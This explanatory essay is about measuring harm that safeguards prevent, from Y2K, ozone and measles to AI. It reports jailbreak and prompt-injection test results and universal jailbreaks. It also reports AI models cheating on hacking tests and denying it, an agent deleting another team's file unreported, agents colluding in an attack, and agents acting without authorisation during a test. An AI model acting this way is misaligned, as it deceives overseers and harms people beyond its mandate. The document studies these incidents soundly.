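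To estimate what the treaty prevented, scientists run a model of the atmosphere with and without it. The best-known of these "world avoided" simulations is by Paul Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* They assumed production would have grown by 3% a year. In their model, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the sunburning radiation on a summer day in places such as Washington or Madrid had more than doubled.

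The 2065 figure is an extreme case, since governments would surely have acted as the damage got worse, and companies might have found cheaper substitutes anyway. Simulations of shorter periods depend less on such guesses. In *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol*, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues (2015) used the actual weather of recent years. They found that without the treaty, the Antarctic hole would have been about 40% larger by 2013, and the Arctic would have had a deep hole in 2011. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues (2013) used another model to estimate that the treaty will prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

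The 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

Without a long record, the change in the ozone hole over the last two years might have suggested that the treaty was failing. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to the WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade and covered 10.5 million square miles on September 18 (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026) attributes the extra loss to the weather and says long-term recovery is still on track.

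Monitoring has also caught cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again soon afterwards.

This evidence hasn't convinced everybody. In 2022 the American commentator Matt Walsh pointed out that nobody talks about the ozone hole or acid rain any more, and suggested that they had never been a real threat. The critic of Tabarrok's paper in Marginal Revolution took a similar view. But a few commentators don't show what most people think, and governments have carried on regardless.

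### Measles

Before the vaccine arrived in 1963, nearly every American child caught measles, and it killed 400 to 500 people a year. In 2004 the country had 37 cases. Many younger doctors have never seen a patient with measles. The vaccine still causes fevers and, rarely, seizures, so a parent may know a child who reacted badly to the vaccine but no child who has had measles.

In *The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)*, Robert Chen and colleagues (1994) described how, as a disease disappears, people can worry more about the vaccine's side effects and some stop vaccinating. An outbreak then reminds people why the vaccine existed, and they start vaccinating again. This is much like the prevention cycle in disaster budgets, except that parents make the decisions.

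Researchers use *complacency* to mean the belief that a disease is too small a risk to bother vaccinating against. Noni MacDonald (2015), in *Vaccine hesitancy*, distinguishes it from distrust of the vaccine or its providers, and from inconvenience. A parent who thinks measles is a mild rash is complacent, but one who refuses the vaccine because they think it causes autism may still be terrified of measles.

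There is decent evidence that complacency reduces vaccination. Tomas Philipson (1996), in *Private Vaccination and Public Health*, found that American parents vaccinated their children earlier when there was more measles in their state. Emily Oster (2018), in *Does disease cause vaccination?*, found that a large whooping cough outbreak in a county cut the share of unvaccinated children starting kindergarten there by about 28%. But the effect of perceived risk is modest. Noel Brewer and colleagues (2007) combined 34 studies of adults and found a correlation of 0.26 between thinking an illness likely and getting vaccinated, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in who got vaccinated.

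Distrust can reduce vaccination much faster than unfamiliarity with a disease does. In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield suggested a link between autism and the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), in a paper that *The Lancet* later retracted. The share of English two-year-olds who had received the vaccine fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to 80% in 2003–04. Measles was already rare before the scare, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the sudden fall, although it may have made the risk of refusing the vaccine seem small.

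Poor access was a large part of the problem in the American outbreaks of 1989 to 1991, when about 55,000 people caught measles and more than 120 died. Many were small children in poor city neighbourhoods who had missed their vaccinations. Congress then paid for free vaccines. Coverage among small children rose to about 90% and stayed near that level for two decades, while measles almost vanished. If unfamiliarity were enough to stop people vaccinating, coverage should have fallen during those years. (School entry rules helped, because they make even a complacent parent act.)

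The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health (2025), in *Vaccination in the UK*, found that practical obstacles such as trouble booking an appointment still keep many British families from vaccinating. In a 2025 survey by *The Washington Post* and the health research group KFF, about one in six American parents had skipped or delayed a childhood vaccine other than those for flu and COVID-19. About two-thirds of these parents gave side effects as a major reason. About half said not all the recommended vaccines were necessary, which is closer to complacency, and many gave both reasons.

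Measles can spread after only a small drop in vaccination. Someone with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune, so more than 93% of people (1 − 1/15) must be immune for each patient to infect fewer than one other person on average. Two doses protect about 97% of those who get them, so about 96% of people need both. Among American kindergartners, the share with both doses fell from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.5% in 2024–25, so the share without both rose by more than half.

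Formal exemptions from school vaccine rules rose by only about one percentage point over the same period. The rest of the fall in vaccination must be among children without an exemption, whose parents may have missed an appointment or not submitted a form. Even the exemptions don't show whether parents thought measles was harmless or the vaccine dangerous.

National averages also hide places where far fewer children are protected. In 2025, an outbreak that began in a Mennonite community in West Texas reached 762 cases, a third of the national total for the year, and two unvaccinated children died. In November, Canada lost its official status as a country free of continuous measles transmission. An outbreak that began in South Carolina that autumn grew larger than the one in Texas. By the end of February 2026, the United States had confirmed more than 1,100 cases that year, about half as many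 as in all of 2025.

### Comparing the three

| | Y2K | Ozone layer | Measles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible damage beforehand | Minor glitches and failed tests | A measured hole over Antarctica | Millions of sick children every year |
| Measured trend | Share of systems repaired, until 1999 | Ozone levels since the 1950s | Cases and vaccination rates |
| Published estimate of what would have happened | None of similar quality | "World avoided" simulations | Estimates of deaths prevented |
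| Institution that keeps reporting | None after early 2000 | Assessments at least every four years | National health agencies and the WHO |
| Kind of work | Mostly a single repair | Permanent ban, with monitoring | Must be repeated for every child |

Measles vaccination has fallen despite strong evidence of its benefits, which suggests that good evidence is not enough to sustain public support. Andrew Shattock and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health*, estimated that measles vaccines had prevented about 94 million deaths worldwide in 50 years. No estimate for ozone or Y2K comes close, and agencies publish new measles case counts all the time.

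Measles may be harder because the work has to be repeated. About 3.6 million babies are born in the United States every year, and somebody has to take each of them to a clinic twice. The ozone treaty requires much less of ordinary people. People who think the ozone hole was a hoax still buy refrigerators without CFCs, because shops don't sell any other kind.

For the same reason, the treaty's survival is weak evidence of how well the public remembers the danger. A handful of companies made most of the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements, so the treaty might have lasted without any assessments. Y2K and the ozone layer differ in almost every row of the table, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Success is also measured differently in each case, by a poll for Y2K, government policy for ozone and parents' behaviour for measles.

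An institution that keeps reporting also needs money and trust. The WMO warns that it is losing the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery because the monitoring network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). In November 2025, under a health secretary who had campaigned against vaccines for years, the CDC changed its website to cast doubt on its earlier statement that vaccines don't cause autism. The agency still counts measles cases, but parents now have less reason to trust its advice on preventing them.

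Forgetting Y2K does less direct harm, because the repaired computers keep working whatever people think of the repairs. But it may lead people to dismiss other warnings. Thomas complains that people now cite Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change.

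## How can a harm that did not happen be shown?

Scientists estimated the harm the ozone treaty prevented, but nobody produced a comparable estimate for Y2K. There are five main ways to gather evidence of prevented harm, and the most convincing is often to switch a safeguard off in a test and see what happens. Such a test measures how well the safeguard works, but not how much harm it has prevented, because that also depends on how often the danger comes up in real life. AI companies and government testers publish many test results and counts of blocked users, few of which provide an estimate of prevented harm.

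### What an estimate needs

An estimate of prevented harm has three parts:

harm prevented = number of dangerous occasions × (chance of harm without the safeguard − chance of harm with it) × damage each time

Suppose criminals send a company 1,000 fake invoices a year for $20,000 each. Clerks working alone would pay 5% of them, but the company requires a second person to check every invoice, so it pays only 1%. The checking rule therefore saves 1,000 × 0.04 × $20,000, or $800,000 a year. If the company credited the rule with stopping all 990 unpaid fake invoices, it would claim savings of $19.8 million, which is about 25 times too much because the clerks would have caught 950 of them anyway.

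The formula assumes that criminals would send the same number of invoices without the rule. They might send more if more invoices got paid, and then the rule would save more than $800,000.

### Models, comparisons and tests

A *modelled counterfactual*, such as the "world avoided" simulations of the ozone layer, estimates all three parts together. Researchers first check that the model reproduces what happened, then run it without the safeguard. If the model matches measured ozone levels, its chemistry is probably about right, but no measurement can confirm the assumption about what people would have done without the treaty.

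Nobody has an equivalent model for AI disasters, partly because there are no past disasters to check one against. Analysts can still multiply their best guesses, but the errors multiply too. If each of four guesses could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be wrong by a factor of 81.

Researchers can also compare places or systems that have a safeguard with others that don't, as Quiggin did with Italy and Y2K. But a safeguard in one place can also help places without it, as foreign repairs helped Italy, which makes the safeguard look less useful than it is.

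With AI, the error could easily go the other way. Suppose two AI models each have 40 criminal users, and one company blocks all of its 40, who then switch to the other model. The unprotected model now has 80 criminal users and the protected one has none. Comparing the two models makes the safeguard look very effective, although as many criminals are using them as before.

Criminals blocked by a closed model's safeguards may well switch to an *open-weight* model, which people can download and strip of its safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an *AI safety institute*, a government body that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore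 only delay some attacks, though a few months could be long enough for defenders to fix the weaknesses that attackers would have used.

With software, it is easy to turn a safeguard off and repeat the test to see what happens, which nobody would do with a town's levee. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested a very simple safeguard, telling AI models not to cheat. Each of 22 models attempted 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. One set didn't mention cheating, while the strictest listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% with the strictest one.

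Only the instructions changed, so they almost certainly caused the fall in cheating. But four models sometimes cheated more after a warning, which the average does not show. Models also shifted from looking up solutions online to searching the testing system for the answers, so some of the cheating changed form rather than stopped.

Anthropic ran a similar test on filters that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues sent 10,000 artificial attacks to a Claude model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. This is good evidence that the filters stop attacks of this kind, but little evidence of how many people are trying to build weapons with Claude or how far they would get with its answers.

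Such results also go out of date. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for getting round even the best-defended systems.

### Aviation's near-miss reports

In the autumn of 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an air traffic controller while approaching Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. The pilots told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board, according to NASA (2021).

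In 1976 the US government started the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) so that pilots, controllers, mechanics and others could report mistakes in confidence. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, helps pay for it, but NASA runs it because people are more willing to confess to an agency that can't punish them.

According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, a pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, or anyone the FAA has found breaking a rule in the past five years.

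Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender. They then remove all identifying details and destroy the original. NASA can't order anybody to fix a hazard, so it sends an alert to someone who can. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots wouldn't mistake a stretch of pavement for part of the area where planes taxi.

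By the end of 2023 ASRS had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. These numbers measure the system's activity. Some of the alerts may have prevented crashes, but perhaps no pilot would ever have turned onto that stretch of pavement in Los Angeles, even without an alert.

The number of reports is a poor measure of danger, too. It grew from about 400 a month in the early years to 8,841 a month in 2023, although flying became much safer over that period. More flights and easier online reporting probably explain much of the growth. In 2020 the number fell by 39%, mostly because the pandemic grounded planes. NASA also doesn't check whether the reports are true, according to its *ASRS Database Online*.

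Surveying a random sample of pilots could in principle give proper rates. NASA tried this, but many pilots gave implausibly high numbers, according to a review by the National Academies.

The reports are better for learning how things go wrong. According to AOPA, an American pilots' association, they led to the *sterile cockpit* rule, which bans unnecessary conversation among pilots at critical moments such as takeoff and landing.

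Near-miss records don't help if nobody acts on them. After the collision over Washington in January 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looked at several records of close calls near the airport. Its chairwoman, Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, gives these figures:

| Measure | Average per month |
|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to one voluntary programme (2020–2024) | 1.5 |
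| Helicopters on two routes within 500 feet of a plane (2018–2025) | 5.6 |
| Cockpit systems telling pilots to climb or descend (2023–2025) | 15 |
| Planes and helicopters within a nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically (2021–2024) | 390 |

By the broadest measure, there were about 260 times as many close calls as the pilots reported, but most were not near-crashes. WFDD, a North Carolina radio station, reports 15,214 close calls among 944,179 commercial takeoffs and landings. In 85 of these close calls, or about one for every 11,000 takeoffs and landings, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

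Counting every alert as a prevented collision also exaggerates how many collisions a safeguard prevents. According to research that Homendy cites, 81–87% of the conflict alerts that air traffic controllers receive are nuisance alerts. When controllers did act, two-thirds of the time they had begun before the alert went off.

NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) reports that the FAA had data on repeated close encounters but did not analyse them properly or act in time. Lawmakers apparently didn't know about the near misses when Congress added ten daily flights at the airport in 2024, according to Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions* (2025). Controllers often relied on pilots to keep clear of each other by sight. Because this had worked so many times, a dangerous exception was harder to notice, much as safe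 landings had reassured NASA about the foam on the space shuttle.

### Measuring the danger itself

The fifth method is to measure the hazard, as scientists do with ozone and health agencies do with measles. It gives a direct answer to people who think the danger has gone away. AISI, for example, measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can finish without help. That length has been doubling every few months, and the doubling has sped up. This is evidence that the models are becoming more able to do harm, but it can't show how many attacks there would have been without safeguards.

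Measurements of dangerous abilities can also be too high because models cheat. In Kouremetis's tests, models given no warning about cheating passed an average of 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. In an AISI study, all five models cheated on hacking tasks, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). A company that overestimates its model's hacking skills may also overestimate the harm that its safeguards prevent.

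Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that researchers concentrate on visible failures and neglect quieter ones. For instance, a lawyer who gets a hundred good answers from an AI system may stop checking and then miss a plausible mistake in the next one. The paper has no new data on how common this is. If they are right, AI may seem to have caused little harm partly because some failures went unnoticed.

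### What AI testers and companies publish

By late 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models but had shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report, published that December, was AISI's first public account of the trends it had found. The report's best evidence on safeguards concerns the *universal jailbreak*, a general method for getting round a model's safety rules. AISI's testers took minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later generation, about 40 times as long, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

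This shows that the safeguards improved, though AISI was still able to get past every system it tested. How much harm the improvement prevents depends on whether attackers give up after a few hours, which nobody has measured.

Testing a model before release can provide more direct evidence. If testers find a way to get weapons advice from the model, and the same attack fails after the company's fix, then the weakness was real and the fix worked. That doesn't prove a criminal would have found the weakness.

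In October 2025 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. Counts like this mostly measure enforcement, not prevented harm, because a banned group can open new accounts or switch to another company's model. OpenAI also said these groups mainly used AI to do familiar things faster. If so, the bans may have slowed them down without stopping them.

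An Anthropic report from November 2025 describes an operation in which hackers whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic then banned the accounts and warned the victims. The break-ins are evidence that the danger was real, and the bans may have protected some of the other targets. To find out whether they did, investigators would have to learn what the hackers did next.

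*System cards*, the reports that companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests, sometimes compare results with and without safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 did this for *prompt injection*, in which a web page or email contains hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. Extra safeguards cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 29% to 11%, so they stopped about six in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

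That supplies the middle part of the formula. To estimate the harm prevented, Anthropic would also need to know how many such attacks its customers face and how much harm a successful one does them.

Outside investigators can supply facts that a company might prefer to leave out. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) helps show what agents may do when the safeguards around them fail, but it is not evidence of prevented harm because it describes a failure.

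Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* makes it easier to compare companies. The security startup launched it in December 2026 with 17 kinds of test and reports on 78 models. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

One of the tests uses 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Another test measures how often a single attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons.

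| Model | Cheating on tasks | Chemical safeguards broken in one attempt | Chance of at least one break in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 13% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 44% |

The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the value in the column before it. This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Attackers would succeed more often if they learned from their failures, and less often if they kept repeating a bad idea. Either way, a safeguard that nearly always stops a single attempt may not stop someone who keeps trying.

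These results come close to showing prevented harm for a customer choosing between models. Over 1,000 jobs like those in the test, a business that chose GPT-6.2 Astra instead of Gemini 4 Neon could expect about 72 fewer cases of cheating. But the results can't show which safeguard caused the difference, because the two models differ in many other ways. Real jobs may also offer more or fewer chances to cheat than the test did.

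Gray Swan also runs competitions in which people try to break models. In one from November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded 157,308 times. Hardly any of the roughly 5.5 million blocked attempts were prevented harms, because Gray Swan had invited people to attack.

### What the incident-reporting laws leave out

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a *critical safety incident* to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, largely follows California's law but gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident.

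California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, actually causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

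Only the fourth definition can cover a near miss. If thieves steal a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft doesn't meet the first definition. Neither does a terrorist's attempt that a filter blocks. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the fourth definition, and lawyers could dispute whether it did.

The public will see even less than the state does. California keeps the reports confidential, and from 2027 its Office of Emergency Services will publish yearly summaries without company names. If a summary lists no incidents, readers won't know whether the safeguards worked or the companies failed to notice incidents.

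ASRS accepts reports of almost any hazard, including those that hurt nobody, and encourages pilots to report their own mistakes by waiving some penalties. SB 53 protects employees who raise serious concerns but has no similar waiver for companies. A system like ASRS for AI might therefore collect many incidents that the law misses. Its counts would have the same weaknesses as aviation's, and somebody with the power to fix the problems would have to read the reports.

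### When the evidence has to stay secret

The public did not learn about the repairs to Citicorp Center for 17 years because the people in charge kept them quiet. Secrecy is better justified for some kinds of safety work, because publishing the evidence would help an attacker.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), they say they promptly told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They will not publish how or exactly when they found the weaknesses. The newer *post-quantum* standards aren't affected, so both companies now plan to finish switching to them in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

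This could turn out to be a major success for safety testing. If criminals or foreign spies would soon have found the same weaknesses, the warning gives everyone else time to switch to other cryptography. But outsiders can't estimate any part of the formula. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected cryptography, so nobody else can work out how many systems were in danger or how hard an attack would be.

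Outsiders also don't know when somebody else would have found the weaknesses. If that would have taken 30 years, most organisations would probably have switched by then, and the discovery may have created some danger by showing that the weaknesses exist. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is plausible when several laboratories have powerful models, but the public has to trust the companies on the details.

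Officials made it harder to judge how serious the problem was. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if an attack is possible but difficult. Still, *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled the markets.

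Companies can keep a secret and still preserve the evidence. They could write down now what they found and what an attacker could have done with it, then publish the document once enough systems have switched. In the meantime, they could publish its digital fingerprint, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would no longer match the document if anyone changed a word. Independent cryptographers could also examine the findings in confidence and say publicly how serious they are.

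### When people notice only the side effects

On November 17, 2026, an internal network that the NSA uses for classified messages stopped working properly. The NSA blamed "scheduled routine maintenance". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said organisations had been urgently patching flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, and some systems had not come back up afterwards.

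The disruption to the NSA's internal network lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The agency told employees to arrive at different times to avoid overloading the login system, and the Starbucks at its headquarters closed.

*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that AI had recently helped to find flaws in PHP. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) notes that it was not clear whether AI or people had found the flaw behind the NSA's trouble. Thousands of employees noticed the patch because it went wrong, but they would not have noticed if it also kept out a foreign intelligence service.

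To judge whether the rush was worthwhile, somebody would have to estimate how many break-ins the patches prevented. Investigators could compare organisations that patched at once with others that waited a month. But organisations that patch late may be careless in other ways too, which would make the patches look more effective than they were. The investigators would also need to count the harm done by failed patches, including the NSA's lost days.

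In a more embarrassing case in the summer of 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine AISI test of hacking skills. Stokel-Walker reported the incident for *Scientific American* in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI disclosed it, tightened its security and published an analysis of why one of the models had attempted the attack. Readers who had never heard of AISI's other tests learned about its work because this one got out of control.

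## Which messages win support, and which cost credibility?

An estimate of prevented harm helps a safety programme survive only if people hear and believe it. In one experiment, Americans who read how much damage can be avoided through prevention wanted to spend 12% more on it. Frightening messages also persuade people, and they seem to work better when they include something to do about the danger. False alarms reduce trust, though usually not by much. Safety workers therefore have a reason to exaggerate, since alarm and large claims of success can both bring in money.

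### Telling people what prevention achieves

In *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, 2,618 Americans divided an imaginary $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. All of them first read that natural disasters had caused more than $1 trillion in damage since the 1980s. A randomly chosen third also read that preparedness greatly reduces damage, and that more of it could have cut the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion.

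People who saw only the introduction allocated an average of $44.4 million to preparedness, and those who read about Katrina allocated $5.3 million more. Republicans and Democrats reacted about equally. In another group, reading about the help the government can give victims made no difference, perhaps because people already know about relief.

Living through a disaster didn't make people noticeably keener on preparedness. Neither their own accounts nor county records of damage and injuries predicted how they divided the money. This is surprising, since people buy more flood insurance after a flood. But a flood shows people that the river is dangerous without showing them how much a levee would have saved.

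Participants also considered a dam that would reduce the damage from a flood by about $20 million. On a scale that ran up to 100, average support was 63 when the dam cost $14 million and only about five points higher when it cost $2 million.

No opponent disputed the Katrina message, and participants divided the money immediately after reading it. Its figures also implied that preparation could have prevented 93% of the damage, an extreme number that an agency would have to defend in a real budget debate.

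Voters may also doubt that prevention will work. *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness* (Hartmann 2023) surveyed 810 people in a part of southern Malawi that floods almost every year. Each person chose six times between two imaginary candidates for parliament, whose handling of a recent flood varied at random. A candidate might have worked hard on a preparedness plan or neglected it, and the plan might or might not have limited the damage. Candidates also differed in whether they had attended meetings about relief, donated money to the village, visited the flooded area or been convicted of corruption.

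Villagers rewarded work on relief more than work on a plan. But they rewarded a plan about as much as a donation to the village when the plan limited the damage. Hartmann concludes that voters value effective preparedness as much as effective relief, but expect preparedness to work less well.

The conclusion about expectations is less certain than the one about values. The descriptions told villagers whether each plan had worked, so villagers didn't have to guess and may simply have cared less about planning itself. Some better evidence of pessimism is that people who had seen several candidates whose preparation worked were more willing to reward preparation, though Hartmann calls this only suggestive. Candidates gained the most support by visiting the flooded area, although visits don't prevent flood damage.

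A safety agency should therefore report results as well as effort. For example, it could say "We tested 30 models" and then give a result, such as "We found a way to get weapons advice from this model, and it stopped working after the company's fix."

### Fear, and something to do about it

Many safety campaigns try to frighten people, for example with pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 participants. On average, frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If responses follow a bell curve, the average person who saw such a message was more persuaded than 61% of the comparison group. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

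Messages that used fear had an effect of 0.43 when they also told people that they could carry out the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when they didn't. These figures come from different studies, so other differences between the campaigns may explain part of the gap. Fear also worked better for actions that people take once, such as getting screened for a disease, than for those they have to repeat.

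Most of this research is about health, where people can often protect themselves. People can't test an AI company's models at home, so a warning about AI has to offer something they can do together, such as supporting a bill that requires outside testing. If fear also works better for one-time actions than for repeated ones in politics, it should help more with passing that bill than with defending the testers' budget every year, but no study in the meta-analysis tested this.

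### What false alarms cost

Frightening people is riskier if the danger never appears. Tornado warnings are useful for studying this because, unlike many warnings about technology, they can't prevent the danger, so nobody can credit them when it doesn't appear. Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. Longer notice saved lives to about the same extent, so forecasters could not have reduced casualties just by issuing warnings more or less readily.

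In the southeastern states, by contrast, the share of local warnings that were false alarms didn't predict whether people had taken shelter or made other preparations after a warning. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect*, surveyed about 4,000 people there and found that they hardly knew how often their local warnings were wrong. On average they guessed 39%, while the true figure for their counties was about 87%. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to the next warning, although 44% said they would be more critical of it.

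Lim and colleagues relied on people's accounts of their own behaviour, and false alarms were so common everywhere that there was little variation to study. For about 30% of participants, every tornado warning in their county over five years had been false. Deaths are a better measure than people's memories, but areas with many false alarms may also have flimsier houses or more tornadoes at night, and statistical controls may not fully account for these differences.

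Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which participants decided whether to salt roads before a possible freeze. Some got advice that produced 29 false alarms in 45 recommendations (64%), and others got advice that produced 38 in 56 (68%). The group with more false alarms trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often, but the effect was moderate.

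In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023), 2,000 British residents played a game lasting ten seasons. In each season they had 500 points, worth £5, and said how many they would pay for protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, some people got accurate forecasts, while others got forecasts with too many or too few warnings. In the tenth season, everyone's forecast was accurate. The table shows the average number of points people offered in that season.

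| Forecasts in the first nine seasons | After a warning | After no warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 | 170 |
| Too many warnings | 305 | 170 |
| Too few warnings | 349 | 202 |

When almost half of the earlier seasons had false alarms, people would pay only about 8% less after a warning. The stated probability of extreme weather mattered more than the forecaster's record. Missed dangers made people more cautious, even when the forecast was reassuring.

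People's response to false alarms can be worse in real life than in the game. Carnation, a small town below a dam in Washington State, has sirens to warn people if the dam fails. After repeated false alarms, the mayor still drove up to the evacuation site each time, but nobody joined him, according to Nautilus. Some researchers call the cry-wolf effect a myth, but Bushfire CRC's *Crying Wolf* notes that one of them, when explaining his view, claims only that false alarms don't always weaken warnings.

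Explaining a false alarm seems to help. According to PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023), a briefing from University College London, people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond to the next warning as readily as before. In December 2025, the American earthquake warning system ShakeAlert sent alerts for a magnitude-5.9 earthquake in Nevada that never happened. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) explained the technical causes about six weeks later. The speed and content of the message also matter. In interviews and focus groups in California, people disliked messages that praised them for reacting to a false alert, and mainly wanted to know whether they were safe.

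Stating the odds in advance also helps, because "a 30% chance of a flood" allows for a dry day. PrepareCenter compares a good warning to fire insurance, which isn't a waste of money just because the house didn't burn down. This holds for a single warning, but people should start to doubt a forecaster who gives a 30% chance on ten separate occasions if no flood ever follows. If the forecasts were accurate, the chance of that would be under 3% (0.7¹⁰).

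Tornado warnings also expire, usually in less than an hour. A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe often has no date, so sceptics can call it false at any time, and the people who issued it never have to admit they were wrong. Warnings that AI will have a particular ability by a particular date would be easier to check.

### GPT-2 and the charge of hype

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company released only a version less than a tenth of the full size, saying that people might use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and headlines described GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Two researchers from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it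 had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Sceptics have more evidence here than they usually do when little goes wrong. Once anyone could download the full model, the safeguard was gone, and still no great harm followed. The warning therefore looks excessive for GPT-2 itself, but it was better as a prediction about the technology, since later models did help people produce scams and propaganda. OpenAI had also called the delay an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right, a more modest claim than the one people remember. Many people still bring up GPT-2 when a company describes a new model as dangerous, though nobody has measured how much the episode reduced trust.

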